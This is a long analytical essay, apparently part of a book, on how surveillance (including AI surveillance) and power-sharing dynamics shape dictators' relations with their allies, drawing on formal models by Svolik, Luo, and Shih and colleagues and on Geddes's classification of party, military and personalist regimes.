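A ruler who can see what his allies are doing is harder to overthrow, because plotters have to talk to one another. Suppose the organisers of a coup must approach ten officers, and each conversation has a 2 percent chance of reaching the ruler. The plot then has an 82 percent chance of staying secret. If surveillance raises the risk to 10 percent per conversation, that chance falls to 35 percent, but a plot that needs only three conversations would still have a 73 percent chance. Better surveillance should therefore do more to stop conspiracies that need many people than those of a few commanders who already control forces close to the ruler.

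In Boix and Svolik's terms, this lowers the chance that a rebellion succeeds. In the earlier example of a council that could see the accounts clearly, a fall in that chance from 50 to 30 percent was enough to make the ruler stop keeping his promises.

Surveillance also changes when insiders are in danger. In the earlier example from Melnick and colleagues, raising the ruler's chance of detecting an unreliable member from 20 to 60 percent per period raises a member's risk of dismissal in the first period from 10 to 30 percent. The risk then falls below 2 percent by the fifth period instead of the eleventh. Members who survive the early periods can soon feel secure, and they will accept lower pay. But insiders who see such a system coming will know that the risk is highest at the start.

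Allies can enforce a deal with the ruler more easily when they have information about him, and a working council helps by showing them the revenue. AI could make this monitoring easier. A party committee that once relied on the finance minister's annual report could have software check the treasury's accounts every night. But the software could also report to the ruler alone, so its effect depends on who receives the results. A ruler who is free to choose will probably not send them to the committee.

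Supporters can be worse off when they know what kind of ruler they have, as Gilli and Li (2021) show in an earlier model, *Selectorate's information and dictator's accountability*. Suppose a bad ruler can gain 3 from a harmful policy now, and another term in office is worth 5 to him. If supporters judge him only by his conduct, he behaves well to stay in office. If they already know he is bad, good conduct will not change their minds, so he takes the 3 whether they mean to keep him or remove him.

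Gilli and Li offer this as one reason why rulers such as Robert Mugabe and Hosni Mubarak governed worse over time, though they accept that there were many other causes. The result is compatible with the case for councils because the two concern different information. A council shows allies what the ruler is doing with the money, which he can still change, whereas the supporters Gilli and Li describe learn about his fixed character.

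### Evidence from 65 regimes

Most research on digital surveillance in autocracies concerns ordinary citizens. Martínez Pérez (2026), in *When Algorithms Replace Parties*, examines how surveillance affects the ruling elite. The study covers 65 authoritarian regimes in Africa, the Middle East, Asia and the former Soviet Union from 2000 to 2023.

The argument starts from an older theory that dictators tolerate parties and elections because these reveal who is disloyal and what the public wants. AI surveillance, such as facial recognition and predictive policing, gives the ruler much of this information directly. Insiders who know the ruler can watch them hide their opinions and talk to one another less, so they can no longer bargain as a group. The ruler can then manage with fewer of them.

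Martínez Pérez measures surveillance with Feldstein's (2021) index of AI and big-data surveillance. The political measures come from V-Party, a dataset in which experts rate political parties. The regressions include regime fixed effects, which remove permanent differences between regimes, such as geography or colonial history, so that the analysis compares each regime with itself at other times. They also include year fixed effects, which remove shocks that hit all the regimes in the same year.

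Regimes that adopted AI surveillance had smaller ruling coalitions and more personal rule afterwards. Their ruling parties had more cohesive elites and stronger local organisations, while opposition parties held fewer legislative seats. Martínez Pérez also expected the rise in cohesion to be weaker in older parties. The published abstracts give the direction of these associations but not their size.

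The smaller coalitions fit both selectorate theory and the power-sharing models, because a ruler who needs fewer supporters and one whose allies can no longer rebel would look much the same in these data. The finding on personal rule is a little uncertain, because it is unclear how much it concerns decisions and how much it concerns image. An abstract from April 2026 describes a "personalization of power", while in one from September, Martínez Pérez finds more "personalistic legitimation", meaning that the regime justifies itself by the leader's personal qualities. A ruler can promote his image in this way and still need his generals' consent.

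The rise in elite cohesion could also reflect either agreement or fear. Experts can rate only the disagreement that party elites show, so if insiders are afraid to speak, as the paper argues, their silence will look like unity. A party whose members are waiting for a chance to remove the leader could then get the same score as one whose members agree with him.

### What the study cannot establish

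According to the September abstract, adopting AI surveillance "reduces" the size of the coalition, but the study's design cannot show that surveillance is the cause. Fixed effects control for differences between regimes that never change and for shocks common to all regimes, but not for events inside one regime that affect both surveillance and power. For example, a president might defeat a coup, dismiss half the cabinet and order a facial-recognition system in the same two years. The coalition would shrink as the cameras went up, but the failed coup would have caused both. Rulers who are already concentrating power also have good reason to buy tools that help them do it.

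It is also uncertain whether anyone used the systems to watch insiders. In *Targeting Loyalty*, a companion paper on the same 65 regimes, Martínez Pérez explains that Feldstein's index draws on reports by governments and NGOs, company records and international media. Such sources are good evidence that a city has bought cameras, but much weaker evidence of whose movements the police look up. Where researchers have checked, the targets seem to be people outside the elite. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) reports research by the Institute of Development Studies in several African cities, where cameras clustered in districts where opposition parties organise or protests had taken place. A ruler can feel safer from insiders because the streets are quiet, but that is a different mechanism from the one Martínez Pérez proposes.

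The study is weakest as evidence about machines replacing supporters. Despite the study's title, ruling parties' local networks grew stronger where AI surveillance spread, which suggests that rulers found more work for low-level party members while they needed fewer people at the top. The data also end in 2023, and they include little about AI systems that can read an official's messages and judge his loyalty, and nothing about automated soldiers.

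### Surveillance and co-optation in China

Causal evidence is stronger within China, though it concerns citizens, not insiders. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) studied the Golden Shield Project, a police programme that began with population databases, identity tracking and internet monitoring, and later added street cameras. Most of this technology was not AI.

Xu divides a regime's opponents into radicals, who organise protests, and moderates, who may join them. Radicals hide their views, so a ruler who cannot identify them spends money on public goods to dissuade moderates from protesting. Once surveillance reveals the radicals, arresting them costs less than providing those goods.

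The police ministry introduced the system in different counties at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had completed it with changes over the same years in counties that had not. Where the system was in place, local governments spent more on public security, arrested more political activists, and spent less on welfare, agriculture and other public goods. The comparison assumes that the two groups of counties would otherwise have developed similarly. Xu tested this by matching counties with similar histories, and the results held.

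Martínez Pérez finds a similar pattern across the 65 regimes in *Targeting Loyalty*. AI surveillance was associated with less universal welfare and more clientelism, the exchange of benefits for political support.

These results make selectorate theory harder to apply. In that theory, a shift from public goods to private goods is the main sign that a coalition has become smaller. In Xu's explanation, the ruler cuts public goods once he knows whom to arrest, and the coalition need not change. A fall in welfare after a government installs AI surveillance therefore does not by itself show that W has fallen.

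More recent studies suggest that China uses a great many people for surveillance alongside digital tools. MERICS (2025), a German research institute, describes a system that combines digital surveillance with Mao-era methods of neighbourhood mobilisation and services provided by the party. During fieldwork in Shaanxi Province in 2023, a researcher writing for the Social Science Research Council found that local governments were still recruiting people, recognisable by their red armbands or vests, to watch their neighbourhoods.

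The effect on behaviour may also wear off. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, studied two pilot surveillance projects that happened to coincide with national surveys. People under surveillance complied more with everyday rules, but the effect faded as they got used to being watched and learned how small the risk of punishment was. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, report that recorded incidents of dissent in China have kept rising as surveillance has grown, though they acknowledge that there might have been even more dissent without it.

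Carrozza and colleagues think AI may matter more in countries that never had China's network of neighbourhood committees and local police. Those governments can now buy a ready-made surveillance system. If this is right, a ruler with few informers would gain more from the technology than one who already had millions.

### False alarms and missed plots

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, published in the *Journal of Democracy*, that no dictator can avoid the limits of prediction. Any system that scores people for risk needs a threshold above which the police act. If the threshold is low, the police harass many innocent people, who resent it, and if it is high, real opponents escape. They call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and think governments respond by swinging between low and high thresholds.

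Their main example is China's pandemic health codes, which allowed or barred travel according to a colour on a person's phone. The codes confined many people without a clear explanation. After nationwide protests in November 2022, the government dropped most of its controls within weeks, then pursued some of the protesters.

The dilemma is worst when threats are rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that is 99 percent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It flags nearly all ten, along with about 10,000 innocent people. They conclude that no amount of computing power can change this ratio. That is true at a fixed level of accuracy, but a system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in 100,000 would produce only about ten false alarms. Their argument therefore depends on whether accuracy can rise that far. They doubt it can, because people change their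 behaviour once they know what the system looks for, and officials feed it false data to please their superiors.

The arithmetic is also much kinder to a ruler who is watching his own elite. Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves accept that AI works better on people the state already knows, and a ruler knows all his ministers and generals. If ten people in an elite of 500 are plotting, the results compare as follows:

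| People watched | Plotters or threats | Accuracy | Real threats flagged | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 citizens | 10 | 99% | 10 | 10,000 |
| 500 insiders | 10 | 99% | 10 | 5 |
| 500 insiders | 10 | 90% | 9 | 49 |

If the system is 99 percent accurate, two thirds of the fifteen insiders it flags are plotting, and a ruler could investigate them all. If it is 90 percent accurate, five in six of those flagged are innocent. The lower figure seems more realistic for now, because coups are rare, so a system has few past cases to learn from, and because generals know far more than ordinary citizens about how the state watches people.

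False alarms are also more dangerous for the ruler within the elite, because a general who learns that he is under suspicion may strike first, while a shopkeeper wrongly questioned by the police can do little. In the earlier worked example, a 10 percent yearly risk of dismissal nearly doubled the pay that supporters needed. A system that is 90 percent accurate creates that risk for loyal insiders if the ruler dismisses everyone it flags.

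Lowering the threshold for accusation can even make loyalty less attractive. Suppose a system catches 80 percent of plotters and wrongly accuses 5 percent of loyal insiders. Staying loyal then cuts an insider's risk of being accused by 75 percentage points. If the ruler lowers the threshold so that the system catches 95 percent of plotters but accuses 30 percent of loyal insiders, staying loyal cuts that risk by only 65 points.

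Surveillance can also leave a ruler too confident. Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that frightened people pretend to be content and leaders mistake this for support. *Surveillance Silences the Informed*, a study of Kazakhstan, finds that people with access to foreign or independent news censor themselves the most, so the ruler hears least from the best-informed citizens. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?*, show in a formal model that partly competitive elections can ease the problem by revealing some discontent in a controlled way. If rulers with AI surveillance allow opposition parties fewer seats, as Martínez Pérez finds, they may be giving up a way to check the information that surveillance provides.

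Rulers still need force when surveillance fails to prevent unrest. Iran's government had installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but protests still took place in all 31 provinces in January 2026. By Anastasopoulos and Lian's account, the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have passed 30,000.

The people who operate a surveillance system can also use it for their own ends. In 2022, local officials in the Chinese province of Henan reportedly turned savers' health codes red to stop them from travelling to protest about frozen bank deposits. Officials who can add false warnings can probably also delete true ones, including those about their friends. The ruler can set up a second agency to check the first, as dictators have long done with their secret police, but he then has to buy the loyalty of both.

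## How rulers break free of their allies, or are removed first

A ruler who has to buy the loyalty of two secret police forces depends on both. Some rulers eventually escape this dependence and can dismiss any police chief, general or minister without fearing the rest. Others lose office or their lives trying. Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) argue that researchers should study this concentration of power as a gradual process, because fixed regime labels hide much of the change.

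Allies can stop a ruler only while they are strong enough to win, and they will try only if they know or strongly suspect that he is breaking the bargain. A ruler who wants to govern alone must survive the period when both conditions hold.

### Small steps that allies see poorly

Svolik (2009), in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, models a dictator who can use his position to take a little more power than his allies agreed to, for example by putting a friend in charge of a regiment. The allies can deter him only by threatening a coup, and they cannot easily tell a power grab from a routine promotion. If they overthrow a ruler who kept to the agreement, they destroy a good arrangement, and if the coup fails, they may lose everything. But if they let a real power grab pass, the ruler is stronger the next time.

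A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. A successful coup is worth 10 to each ally and a failed one 0. Doing nothing is worth 8 if the ruler is honest and 4 if he is grabbing power, and the allies initially think the two are equally likely. A suspicious sign, such as an unexplained movement of troops, appears 60 percent of the time when he is grabbing power and 20 percent when he is not. After such a sign, the allies should put the chance of a grab at 75 percent. Doing nothing is then worth 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5, so a coup is worth attempting only if it is more than 50 percent likely to succeed.

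If a coup's chance of success starts at 60 percent and falls by 6 points with each successful grab, the results are:

| Successful grabs so far | Coup's chance of success | Value of a coup | Coup after a suspicious sign? | Coup after clear proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 54% | 5.4 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 48% | 4.8 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 42% | 4.2 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 36% | 3.6 | No | No |

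The first grab gives the ruler a 36 percent chance of falling (0.6 × 0.6), and the second a 32 percent chance. The third is safe unless the allies find proof. Secrecy therefore helps the ruler by hiding some grabs completely and leaving the allies unsure about the ones they glimpse.

An honest ruler is in danger too. Suspicious signs sometimes appear when he has done nothing, so he has a 12 percent chance of falling in every round. A ruler who makes two grabs has a 43 percent chance of surviving both, and an honest one has a slightly smaller chance of surviving seven rounds. Even a ruler with no great appetite for power may therefore decide that taking more of it is the safer course. (The example holds the allies' initial suspicion fixed. Real allies would probably trust a ruler less if they understood this reasoning.)

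Joseph Stalin's career is the main case in the chapter *And Then There Was One!* (Svolik, 2012). He began as a minor figure among better-known revolutionaries, gradually defeated his actual and potential rivals in the leadership, and brought the main Soviet institutions under his personal authority. Svolik opens the chapter with a passage from Montesquieu on how a monarchy decays when the prince "insensibly" (so gradually that they hardly notice) strips other bodies of their privileges.

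### Contested and established rulers

The outcome in Svolik's model is either a contested dictatorship, in which the allies can still credibly threaten to remove the ruler, or an established one, in which he has gained too much power for them to do so. In the example, a ruler becomes established after two power grabs if his allies have only suspicious signs, and after four if they can get proof.

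Svolik uses this distinction to explain why some dictators last for months and others for decades, and why power often becomes more concentrated over time. Allies can overthrow a contested ruler in any year, whereas an established ruler is more likely to die in office or be removed by an uprising or a foreign army. As contested rulers lose power, established ones make up a larger share of those still in office, so the average risk of a coup should fall with time in office.

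*What went wrong for Mugabe*, Almendron's commentary on the 2017 coup in Zimbabwe, reports that a ruler's risk of removal falls over time. It counts 80 dictators since the Second World War who died in office of natural causes. But the falling risk is weaker evidence for Svolik's model than it appears, because the risk could fall even if no ruler gained power.

In the model from Gallego and Pitchik's *An Economic Theory of Leadership Turnover* (2003), random shocks make a dictator's policies less useful to the "kingmakers" who can overthrow him. Abler dictators survive worse shocks, so those who last are abler on average than those who fall.

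The effect of such sorting can be large. If half of all new rulers have a 30 percent chance of falling to a coup each year and the other half have a 5 percent chance, the average risk in the first year is 17.5 percent. Among the survivors, it drops to 9.5 percent by the sixth year and 6 percent by the eleventh, even though no ruler's own risk has changed.

Researchers can tell the two explanations apart only by measuring the same ruler's control in different years, for instance with the personalism index that Geddes and colleagues developed. Svolik's explanation requires the ruler's control to grow before the risk of a coup falls, while sorting by ability does not.

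Robert Mugabe's fall after 37 years in power, when his health was failing, also suggests that an established ruler can become vulnerable again. According to the same commentary, coups remove leaders aged 65 and over less often than younger ones. This seems to conflict with Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's argument that supporters desert an ailing ruler, but both can be true. Old rulers have usually been in office longer, and many are healthy, so age is a poor measure of whether supporters expect a ruler to die soon.

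### When the others unite against the strongest

In Svolik's model, the ruler's allies hesitate because they cannot see clearly what the ruler is doing. In the coalition model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, everyone knows everyone else's exact power, so the members with power of 3, 4 and 5 in the earlier example could safely unite against the one with 10.

The model describes a single moment, but the same rules can be applied at each level that the fourth member might reach:

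| Fourth member's power | Combined power of the other three | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | The three eliminate the fourth member |
| 10 | 12 | The three eliminate the fourth member |
| 11 | 12 | The three eliminate the fourth member |
| 12 | 12 | Neither side can eliminate the other |
| 13 | 12 | The fourth member eliminates the three and rules alone |

The fourth member gains nothing when his power rises from 10 to 11, but a rise from 11 to 13 gives him full control. If his power grows one unit at a time and the others can see it, he passes through a range in which they are able and willing to remove him. He avoids facing them while they are stronger if his power jumps to 13 before they can meet.

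A member with power of 10 would even gain by giving some of it up. If he could credibly cut it to 4.5, the stable group with the least total power would consist of the members with 3, 4 and 4.5. They would eliminate the member with 5, and the member who gave up power would receive 39 percent of the spoils instead of nothing.

Allies who together outweigh the ruler do not always unite, however. If three allies have 2, 4 and 8 units of power, their total of 14 is enough to defeat a ruler who has 13. But the ally with 8 could then eliminate the other two, so those two refuse to take part. The ruler can openly increase his power from 13 to 15, which is more than the allies have together. Whether allies remove a ruler who is visibly and gradually gaining power therefore depends on whether they would be safe from one another afterwards, which is more likely when they are evenly matched.

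Gehlbach and colleagues mention a similar case with five members, whose powers are 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20. The four weaker members can defeat the strongest only by acting together, with a combined power of 22. The member with 10 will not join them, because the other three, with a combined power of 12, would then turn on him. If the strongest member represents Stalin and the second strongest represents Beria, his security chief, the example implies that Beria was safer while Stalin was alive.

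### Sudden gains and gradual ones

In Svolik's model, a ruler with evenly matched allies can best escape them through small steps, because each step is hard to recognise and makes the next one safer. In the coalition model, small steps are the worst way for the same ruler to escape, because the allies see the first dangerous one and act on it.

The models disagree because gains in power are partly hidden in one and fully visible in the other. If the allies in the first example had clear proof of every power grab, they would attempt a coup after the first. If the members with 3, 4 and 5 did not notice the fourth member's power growing, he could pass 12 without provoking them.

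A large enough jump succeeds in both models even when everybody sees the result. In the first example, if a ruler cut a coup's chance of success from 60 to 36 percent in one step, a coup would be worth 3.6 to his allies. They would know he had cheated them, but they would still do better by accepting it than by attempting a coup.

But a ruler can break free this way only if his allies do not see the jump in power coming. *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics* (Luo 2023) studies power grabs that the other side can observe and anticipate. In its model, a ruler and an opposition share a country's income, and the ruler's power is his chance of winning a fight between them. The stronger he is, the less often the opposition can fight. When it cannot, he may get a chance to increase his power, up to a physical limit that depends on factors such as military technology and geography.

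An opposition that expects the ruler to grow stronger has a reason to fight early. To take a simpler case than Luo's, let the country yield 1 a year, let both sides discount each later year by 0.9, and let a fight cost the winner 0.5. Winning is then worth 9.5. If the ruler now has an even chance of winning, fighting today is worth 4.75 to the opposition. If the opposition waits, it can receive at most the whole of this year's income, plus 0.9 times what fighting will be worth next year:

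| Ruler's chance of winning next year | Value to the opposition of fighting next year | Most that waiting can be worth | What the opposition does now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.75 | 5.28 | Waits, for a large enough payment |
| 55% | 4.28 | 4.85 | Waits, for a large enough payment |
| 60% | 3.80 | 4.42 | Fights |
| 80% | 1.90 | 2.71 | Fights |

A gain in power that takes two years to arrange, whether from AI or a new guard regiment, is sudden only for people who did not know about the plan. If the opposition learns beforehand that the ruler will soon have an 80 percent chance of winning, he cannot buy peace even with the country's entire income. If it finds out only afterwards, it has to settle for much less.

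The table also shows that visible, gradual gains don't always provoke removal. A ruler who gains 5 points a year can keep the peace, but he must give the opposition about 90 percent of the first year's income and slightly less each year after that. A ruler with plenty of money and patience may therefore succeed with a slow, open rise that would get a poor one removed. The coalition model rules out such payments because its members always divide the spoils in proportion to their power.

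In Luo's full model, the ruler sometimes voluntarily stops accumulating power before reaching the physical limit. He and the opposition can settle on a lower permissible level, which he doesn't exceed because the opposition would fight him if he did. Several such levels may be possible in the same country, which could explain why similar regimes limit their rulers to different degrees.

No such deal is possible if the physical limit is extremely low or extremely high. When it is very low, the opposition has little reason to start a destructive war over the small amount of growth left, so its threat to fight is not believable. When it is very high, a ruler who gets the chance can become so strong that the opposition will rarely be able to punish him. Between these extremes, raising the limit can make a ruler easier to restrain, because the opposition has more to fear from a ruler who breaks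 the deal, which makes its threat to fight more believable.

But these deals are fragile. If the opposition suspects that the ruler will take all the power he can, it will fight at the first opportunity. A ruler who expects this has no reason to hold back, so each side's suspicion proves correct.

### Why allies who could stop a ruler wait

Strong insiders have often let a ruler become more powerful than them. In Indonesia, President Suharto gradually turned the army from an equal partner into a tool of the presidency. In Russia, Vladimir Putin steadily subdued the powerful business magnates, security officials and technocrats from Boris Yeltsin's time.

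The allies' failure is partly a free-rider problem. Every insider is safer if somebody restrains the ruler, but whoever tries bears the risk. Suppose each insider gains 10 if the ruler is restrained, and the one who restrains him loses 2. An insider who is the only one able to restrain him will do so, but if two are able, each will be tempted to leave it to the other. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each acts with a probability of 80 percent, so there is a 4 percent chance that neither does.

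With five insiders, each acts only a third of the time, and the chance that nobody acts rises to 13 percent; with ten, it rises to 17 percent. So the more insiders there are who could each stop the ruler, the more likely it is that none will. The problem disappears if the insiders can agree in advance on who will act, which gives a ruler another reason to keep them from meeting.

Recent statistical research on autocracies since 1946 fits this reasoning. Army officers attempted fewer coups to replace the leader when the ruling party was strong, and party officials attempted fewer when the army was strong. Party officials attempted more when the army relied heavily on armoured vehicles, which are slow and hard to use in a quick coup. A one-standard-deviation increase in this reliance went with a 12 percent rise in the likelihood of such an attempt, perhaps because party officials could no longer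 count on the army to act for them.

Explanations other than free riding are possible. Where the party is strong, the ruler may behave better, so officers have less to resist. They may also fear that the party would side with the ruler, or would turn on them after he fell, like the member with 8 in the earlier example. The finding on armoured vehicles is some evidence against this second explanation, because slow vehicles hamper an army less when it is defending a ruler than when it is attacking him. But the test is indirect, and we can learn little from it about how insiders resist by means other than coups.

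A ruler can also make waiting more attractive by playing groups off against one another. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model in which he threatens to take money from any group that opposes him and give it to those that do not. Because he can make the same threat to every group, none opposes him and he keeps most of the money.

The period just after a coup can be an especially good time for a new ruler to purge his allies. The officers who removed his predecessor have achieved their aim, and each may doubt that the others would risk a second coup. If so, he can dismiss some of them, even though together they could have overthrown him. On this reasoning, a purge can be a sign that a ruler feels safe for the moment rather than unusually afraid.

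### Lieutenants whom the ruler cannot spare

A ruler may also knowingly let power shift towards an ally. Shih, Zhang and Liu, in *Threats and Political Instability in Authoritarian Regimes*, model a dictator and a lieutenant with different skills. One might be good at fighting foreign enemies and the other at finding enemies at home. Threats arrive at random, and some are severe enough to destroy the regime unless someone highly skilled in the right area deals with them. Nobody knows how skilled a new lieutenant is until he has faced a threat.

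A lieutenant who resolves a crisis also becomes more dangerous. He learns how the institutions under him work, appoints his own followers, and shows other senior figures that he could run the country. In the model, he is certainly weaker than the dictator until he has resolved n crises in a row, and certainly stronger once he has resolved n + 2. After n + 1, neither man can be sure who would win, and both may strike.

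A dictator would prefer to purge a proven lieutenant while it is still safe, but the replacement may be incompetent. Suppose keeping the lieutenant carries a 10 percent risk of a coup this year, half of all possible replacements are incompetent, and the regime collapses if an incompetent one faces a severe threat. If the chance of a severe threat is 10 percent, a purge carries a 5 percent risk of collapse, so the dictator is safer purging the lieutenant. If the chance is 40 percent, that risk rises to 20 percent, and the dictator is safer keeping him. But the lieutenant also gains power four times as fast when threats come four times as often.

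Shih and colleagues can produce a stable partnership, a purge, a coup or a civil war by changing only how often threats occur. The partnership can last even after the lieutenant is strong enough to win, because he may need the dictator's skill against the next threat. High pay for the lieutenant is neither necessary nor sufficient for this stability, as long as he earns less than the dictator.

Shih and colleagues also find that a dictator who can purge always prefers a competent lieutenant when threats could destroy the regime. Rulers in Egorov and Sonin's model can settle for less able but safer advisers because they can always pay for precautions instead, but the dictator in Shih and colleagues' model has no substitute for skill. A ruler who had one, whether a machine or an ally without followers, could purge the lieutenant much earlier.

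A dictator and a rising lieutenant also have less reason to strike first if they could bear to lose power peacefully. A dictator who expects a comfortable retirement can tolerate the lieutenant for longer than one who expects to be shot. Shih and colleagues suggest that Deng Xiaoping's generous pensions for senior Chinese officials, including some the party had purged, may have contributed to China's relative political stability until recently.

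## Party, military and personalist regimes

What happens to dictators after they lose office depends heavily on who else holds power in the regime. According to Geddes, Wright and Frantz in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), 69 percent of dictators who ruled through a personal circle faced exile, prison or death immediately after losing office. The figure was 37 percent for leaders who ruled through a party, with military rulers and monarchs in between.

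The regime-type approach began with *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (Geddes 1999), which argues that dictatorships differ from one another as much as they differ from democracies.

### Who controls the regime

Geddes classifies autocracies by which group controls policy and the choice of leaders. Her later work with Wright and Frantz also considers control of the security forces. In a party regime, a party organisation controls officials' careers and can restrain the leader at least sometimes, as the PRI did in Mexico. In a military regime, a group of officers decides who leads and has some say over policy. Brazil's senior officers picked each president between 1964 and 1985. In a personalist regime, one person largely decides who holds office.

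A leader's military rank or party is a poor guide to regime type. Idi Amin was a general who took power in a coup, but Geddes classes his regime as personalist because he shut most of Uganda's army out of decisions. Juan Perón's regime in Argentina was also personalist, because he founded a party but kept nearly all decisions for himself. The 2014 data add monarchies and two rarer types. One is oligarchy, such as South Africa before 1994, where competitive elections excluded most of the population. The other is indirect military rule, where elected politicians govern but the army bans popular parties or dictates key policies.

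### What insiders have to lose

Officers, party officials and a ruler's personal clients all quarrel among themselves. Geddes argues that their quarrels end differently because each group faces a different future if the regime falls.

Most professional soldiers, on this account, care more about the army's unity and effectiveness than about governing. Geddes illustrates this with a game between a majority of officers who would rather stay in barracks and a minority who would rather rule:

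| What the officers do | Value to the majority | Value to the minority |
|---|---|---|
| All stay in barracks | 5 | 4 |
| All support military rule | 4 | 5 |
| Only the minority attempts a coup | 3 | −20 |
| The majority takes power against the minority's opposition | 0 | −10 |

Both united outcomes are equilibria. Officers will go along with existing military rule or a withdrawal from it, even if they would prefer the other, because a split is worse for everyone.

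This also explains why an officer's guess about what other officers will do matters so much. In 1981 a small group of plotters seized the Spanish parliament and expected the rest of the army to follow. King Juan Carlos telephoned the regional commanders and told them he would resist. Some obeyed out of loyalty, and others because they inferred from the king's stand which side their colleagues would probably take.

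When a dispute threatens to split a governing army, most officers prefer to give up power, because all but the most senior can resume their military careers. A nervous new government often increases the military's budget as well.

Unlike military officers, party officials cannot return to the barracks if they lose power. In Geddes's example, the leader's faction gets a payoff of 10 and a rival faction gets 8 if they hold office together. If the leader's faction excludes its rivals, it gets 9 and they get 3, and if the party loses power altogether, both do much worse. Even the stronger faction loses a little by excluding the weaker one, which is why established parties usually co-opt their critics.

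When the factions are instead cliques around one ruler, an excluded clique may face poverty, exile, prison or assassination. The winners may gain from excluding it because they then share the bribes and monopolies among fewer people, as members of a small winning coalition do in selectorate theory. Neither clique will leave willingly, because its members have no political base of their own and have taken part in the regime's corruption, so they expect to fall with the ruler. They may also fear him. In Democracy Paradox's *Erica Frantz says Personalist Parties are Democracy’s Latest Threat* (2026), Frantz describes a Russian elite that cannot challenge Vladimir Putin and lives in fear of purges.

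### How long each type lasts and how it ends

Geddes's 1999 data cover 163 authoritarian regimes that existed after 1945 and lasted at least three years. The pure types compare as follows:

| | Military | Personalist | Single-party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of regimes that had ended | 8.8 years | 15.1 years | 22.7 years |
| Share that fell in an average five-year period | 35% | 20% | 8% |
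| Average change in income per person in the year before the fall | +0.4% | −0.5% | −4% |
| Share still in power in 1998 | 11% | 16% | 50% |

Military regimes gave up power when economic conditions were poor, while party regimes survived until conditions were very bad. Personalist regimes could survive ordinary poor performance, since a ruler needs little growth to pay a small group of supporters, but not a collapse that left soldiers and officials unpaid.

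The 2014 data cover 280 regimes between 1946 and 2010, including the shortest ones, which earlier data left out. The median length of military and personalist regimes in these data is eight years. An average of 15 years is a poor guide to how long a new personal ruler will last, because a few very long dictatorships pull it upwards. In Geddes's figures, personalist regimes collapsed more often than party regimes but considerably less often than military ones, whereas Science Norway's *This type of dictator is becoming more common* (2025) reports that they collapse more often than any other type.

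The three types of regime also end differently. Force (a coup, an uprising, insurgents or a foreign army) ended more than 80 percent of the personalist regimes in the 2014 data and more than 60 percent of the party regimes, but fewer than half of the military regimes. Military rulers more often negotiate their exit. Fewer than one in five forced endings led to democracy, compared with nearly three quarters of endings without force. Geddes and colleagues caution that these are raw comparisons, and that poverty or a weak civil society might explain both the violence and what followed it.

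These survival figures describe mainly twentieth-century dictatorships. The newer *Political Regimes of the World Dataset, v.3.0* classifies autocracies up to 2024 as absolute monarchies, oligarchies, or military, party-based or personalist regimes. Its categories resemble Geddes's, but a researcher combining the two datasets would have to check that they classify countries the same way.

The 1999 study probably exaggerates how much longer personalist regimes last than military ones. Many regimes begin as juntas and become personal later, and Geddes classified these by their later, usually more stable, period. Suppose all juntas were equally likely to fall in any year, and the leader of every junta that survived five years then took personal control. Every regime labelled military would have lasted less than five years and every regime labelled personalist at least five, even if personal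 control did not help anyone stay in power. This classification cannot explain why party regimes last so long, because most of them did not start as juntas.

### Measuring personal rule by degree

A ruler who spends ten years turning a party into a personal instrument does not cross from one type to another on a particular day. Wright (2021), in *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule*, therefore treats party dominance, military rule and personalism as three separate scales, on which a regime can move from year to year. The personalism score draws on eight items:

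- The ruler personally controls the security apparatus.
- The ruler personally controls appointments to high office.
- The ruler has created a paramilitary force.
- The ruler promotes officers for their loyalty.
- The ruler purges officers.
- The ruler created the party that supports the regime.
- The ruler controls appointments to the party's executive committee.
- That committee does not exist, or merely approves the ruler's decisions.

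Personalism can't be observed directly, so a statistical model infers it from the pattern of answers, much as an examiner infers a student's ability from questions of unequal difficulty. The items are only loosely related, with correlations from about 0.1 to 0.5. A ruler may dominate the party while officers still run the army, or the reverse, so two regimes with the same score can have different weak points.

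Wright finds that personalism, as these scales measure it, is distinct from how undemocratic a country is. A collective leadership can be as repressive as a personal one. Wright also finds that older typologies miss most changes in personalism over time. None of the eight items covers who controls a surveillance system or a fleet of drones, though a researcher could count both as part of the security apparatus.

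### The trend towards personal rule

Democracy Digest's *The new dictators* quotes figures from Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, who found that personalist regimes made up 23 percent of dictatorships in 1988 and 40 percent by about 2016. Part of this increase comes from the disappearance of other types. The share of party regimes fell by about half at the end of the Cold War, and military regimes had been declining since the 1980s. If the total number of dictatorships fell from 100 to 60 while the number of personalist ones rose from 23 to 24, the personalist share would rise from 23 to 40 percent.

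But some surviving regimes have also become more personalist, so the trend is not just arithmetic. In *The Personalist Penalty*, a study of economic growth, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) point out that Putin and Xi Jinping have both systematically removed institutional checks on their power, though China began with far stronger institutions than Russia. Science Norway lists China, Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Eritrea, Venezuela and Nicaragua as countries that have become personalist dictatorships.

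Kuehn and colleagues argue that the same gradual concentration of authority occurs in many kinds of regime and need not end in fully personal rule. This caution applies to China. Xi's control of the party, the presidency and the armed forces would give him a high score on several items of the index, but the Communist Party, unlike Amin's regime, still has an organisation that could outlive its leader.

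### Do rulers and officers want different things?

Magaloni objects that Geddes has to assume different motives for each type of regime. In Magaloni's theory, every dictator wants to stay in office and extract as much as possible, and party regimes last longer because a party makes the dictator's promises believable. Magaloni also points out that party unity needs explaining, since single-party regimes sometimes fall to palace coups.

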